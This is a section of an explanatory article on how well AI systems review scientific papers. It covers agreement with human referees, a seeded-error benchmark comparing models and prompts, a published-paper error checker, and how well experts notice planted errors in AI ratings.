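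The AI reviewers were much more alike than the human ones. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of the pairs compared, while two humans did so in 3%. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human referee commented on, but made only 46% of the human referee's criticisms. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person would, and a panel of only AI reviewers would miss about half of the human criticisms. The scientists also noted 16 recurring weaknesses that human referees did not share, including limited knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material spread across several files, and overstating minor issues.

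AI reviewers also find problems that people miss. About a quarter of their criticisms were ones that no human reviewer made, and 82% of those were correct. This is a reason to add one AI reviewer to a human panel rather than replace the panel. But the journals had accepted all 82 papers, so the study provides little evidence of how often an AI reviewer would accept a wrong result.

### Seeded errors for AI reviewers

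A benchmark from November 2026 tests that more directly. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They ranged from subtle slips to blatant contradictions, and covered mathematics, numerical results, citations and general problems. The researchers also gave each of their twelve AI reviewers a clean copy of every paper, which the *BMJ* trial lacked, and counted false alarms. (One reviewer, from Stanford, saw only the astrophysics papers.)

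The table shows some of the results. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one was 978 lines of instructions. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines several models with software that checks calculations and opens cited papers.

| AI reviewer | Errors caught, astrophysics | Errors caught, machine learning | Flags on clean astrophysics papers that were false |
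|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 37% | 44% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53% | 72% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 61% | 64% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61% | 81% | 3.4% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 77% | 2.8% |

With the short prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 11% to 12%. The long prompt usually helped, much as the security instruction helped Braz's developers. Knowing that an AI has reviewed something is therefore of very little use unless one also knows which model and instructions were used.

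False alarms were uncommon overall but concentrated in mathematical objections. Among the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical objections to clean astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those to clean machine-learning papers. Referees should work through an AI reviewer's mathematical objections before passing them on to the author.

Skepthical caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 27%. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, even with the long prompt, whereas Skepthical has to open them. Human referees seldom follow links to check references either. Requiring reviewers to look up references is probably more reliable than recommending it, whether the reviewers are people or software.

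These rates are hard to compare with the 29% that *BMJ* referees achieved, because the errors were of different kinds and a referee may stop looking for errors once a paper is clearly unacceptable. AI models inserted the errors and judged most of the results, with a human check on only one paper. The errors may therefore not resemble those that authors make, or those that models make when they do the research.

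Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, tested a checker based on GPT-5 on papers that had already passed peer review. People examined 316 of its flags and confirmed 263 of them (83%) as real mistakes, most of them minor. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 errors inserted on purpose. It also flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 published papers, so the presence of a flag is useless for deciding which papers to reject. Someone still has to decide whether each mistake matters, and the checker's ratings only partly matched people's. People rated 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive and the checker rated 76, with 62 in common.

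None of these studies set out to test AI reviewers on machine-made research. Models often give the same wrong answers, so an AI reviewer may well accept mistakes made by an author built on the same model or a similar one. A model that produces good work can also be poor at judging it. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate when it graded Olympiad proofs.

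A person who relies on an AI reviewer also has to notice when it is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings to test this with experts who rate teaching videos. The experts detected 29% of errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of the largest errors, which were four points off. Teams that use AI reviewers therefore have as much reason to plant mistakes in the AI's reports as in the work under review.
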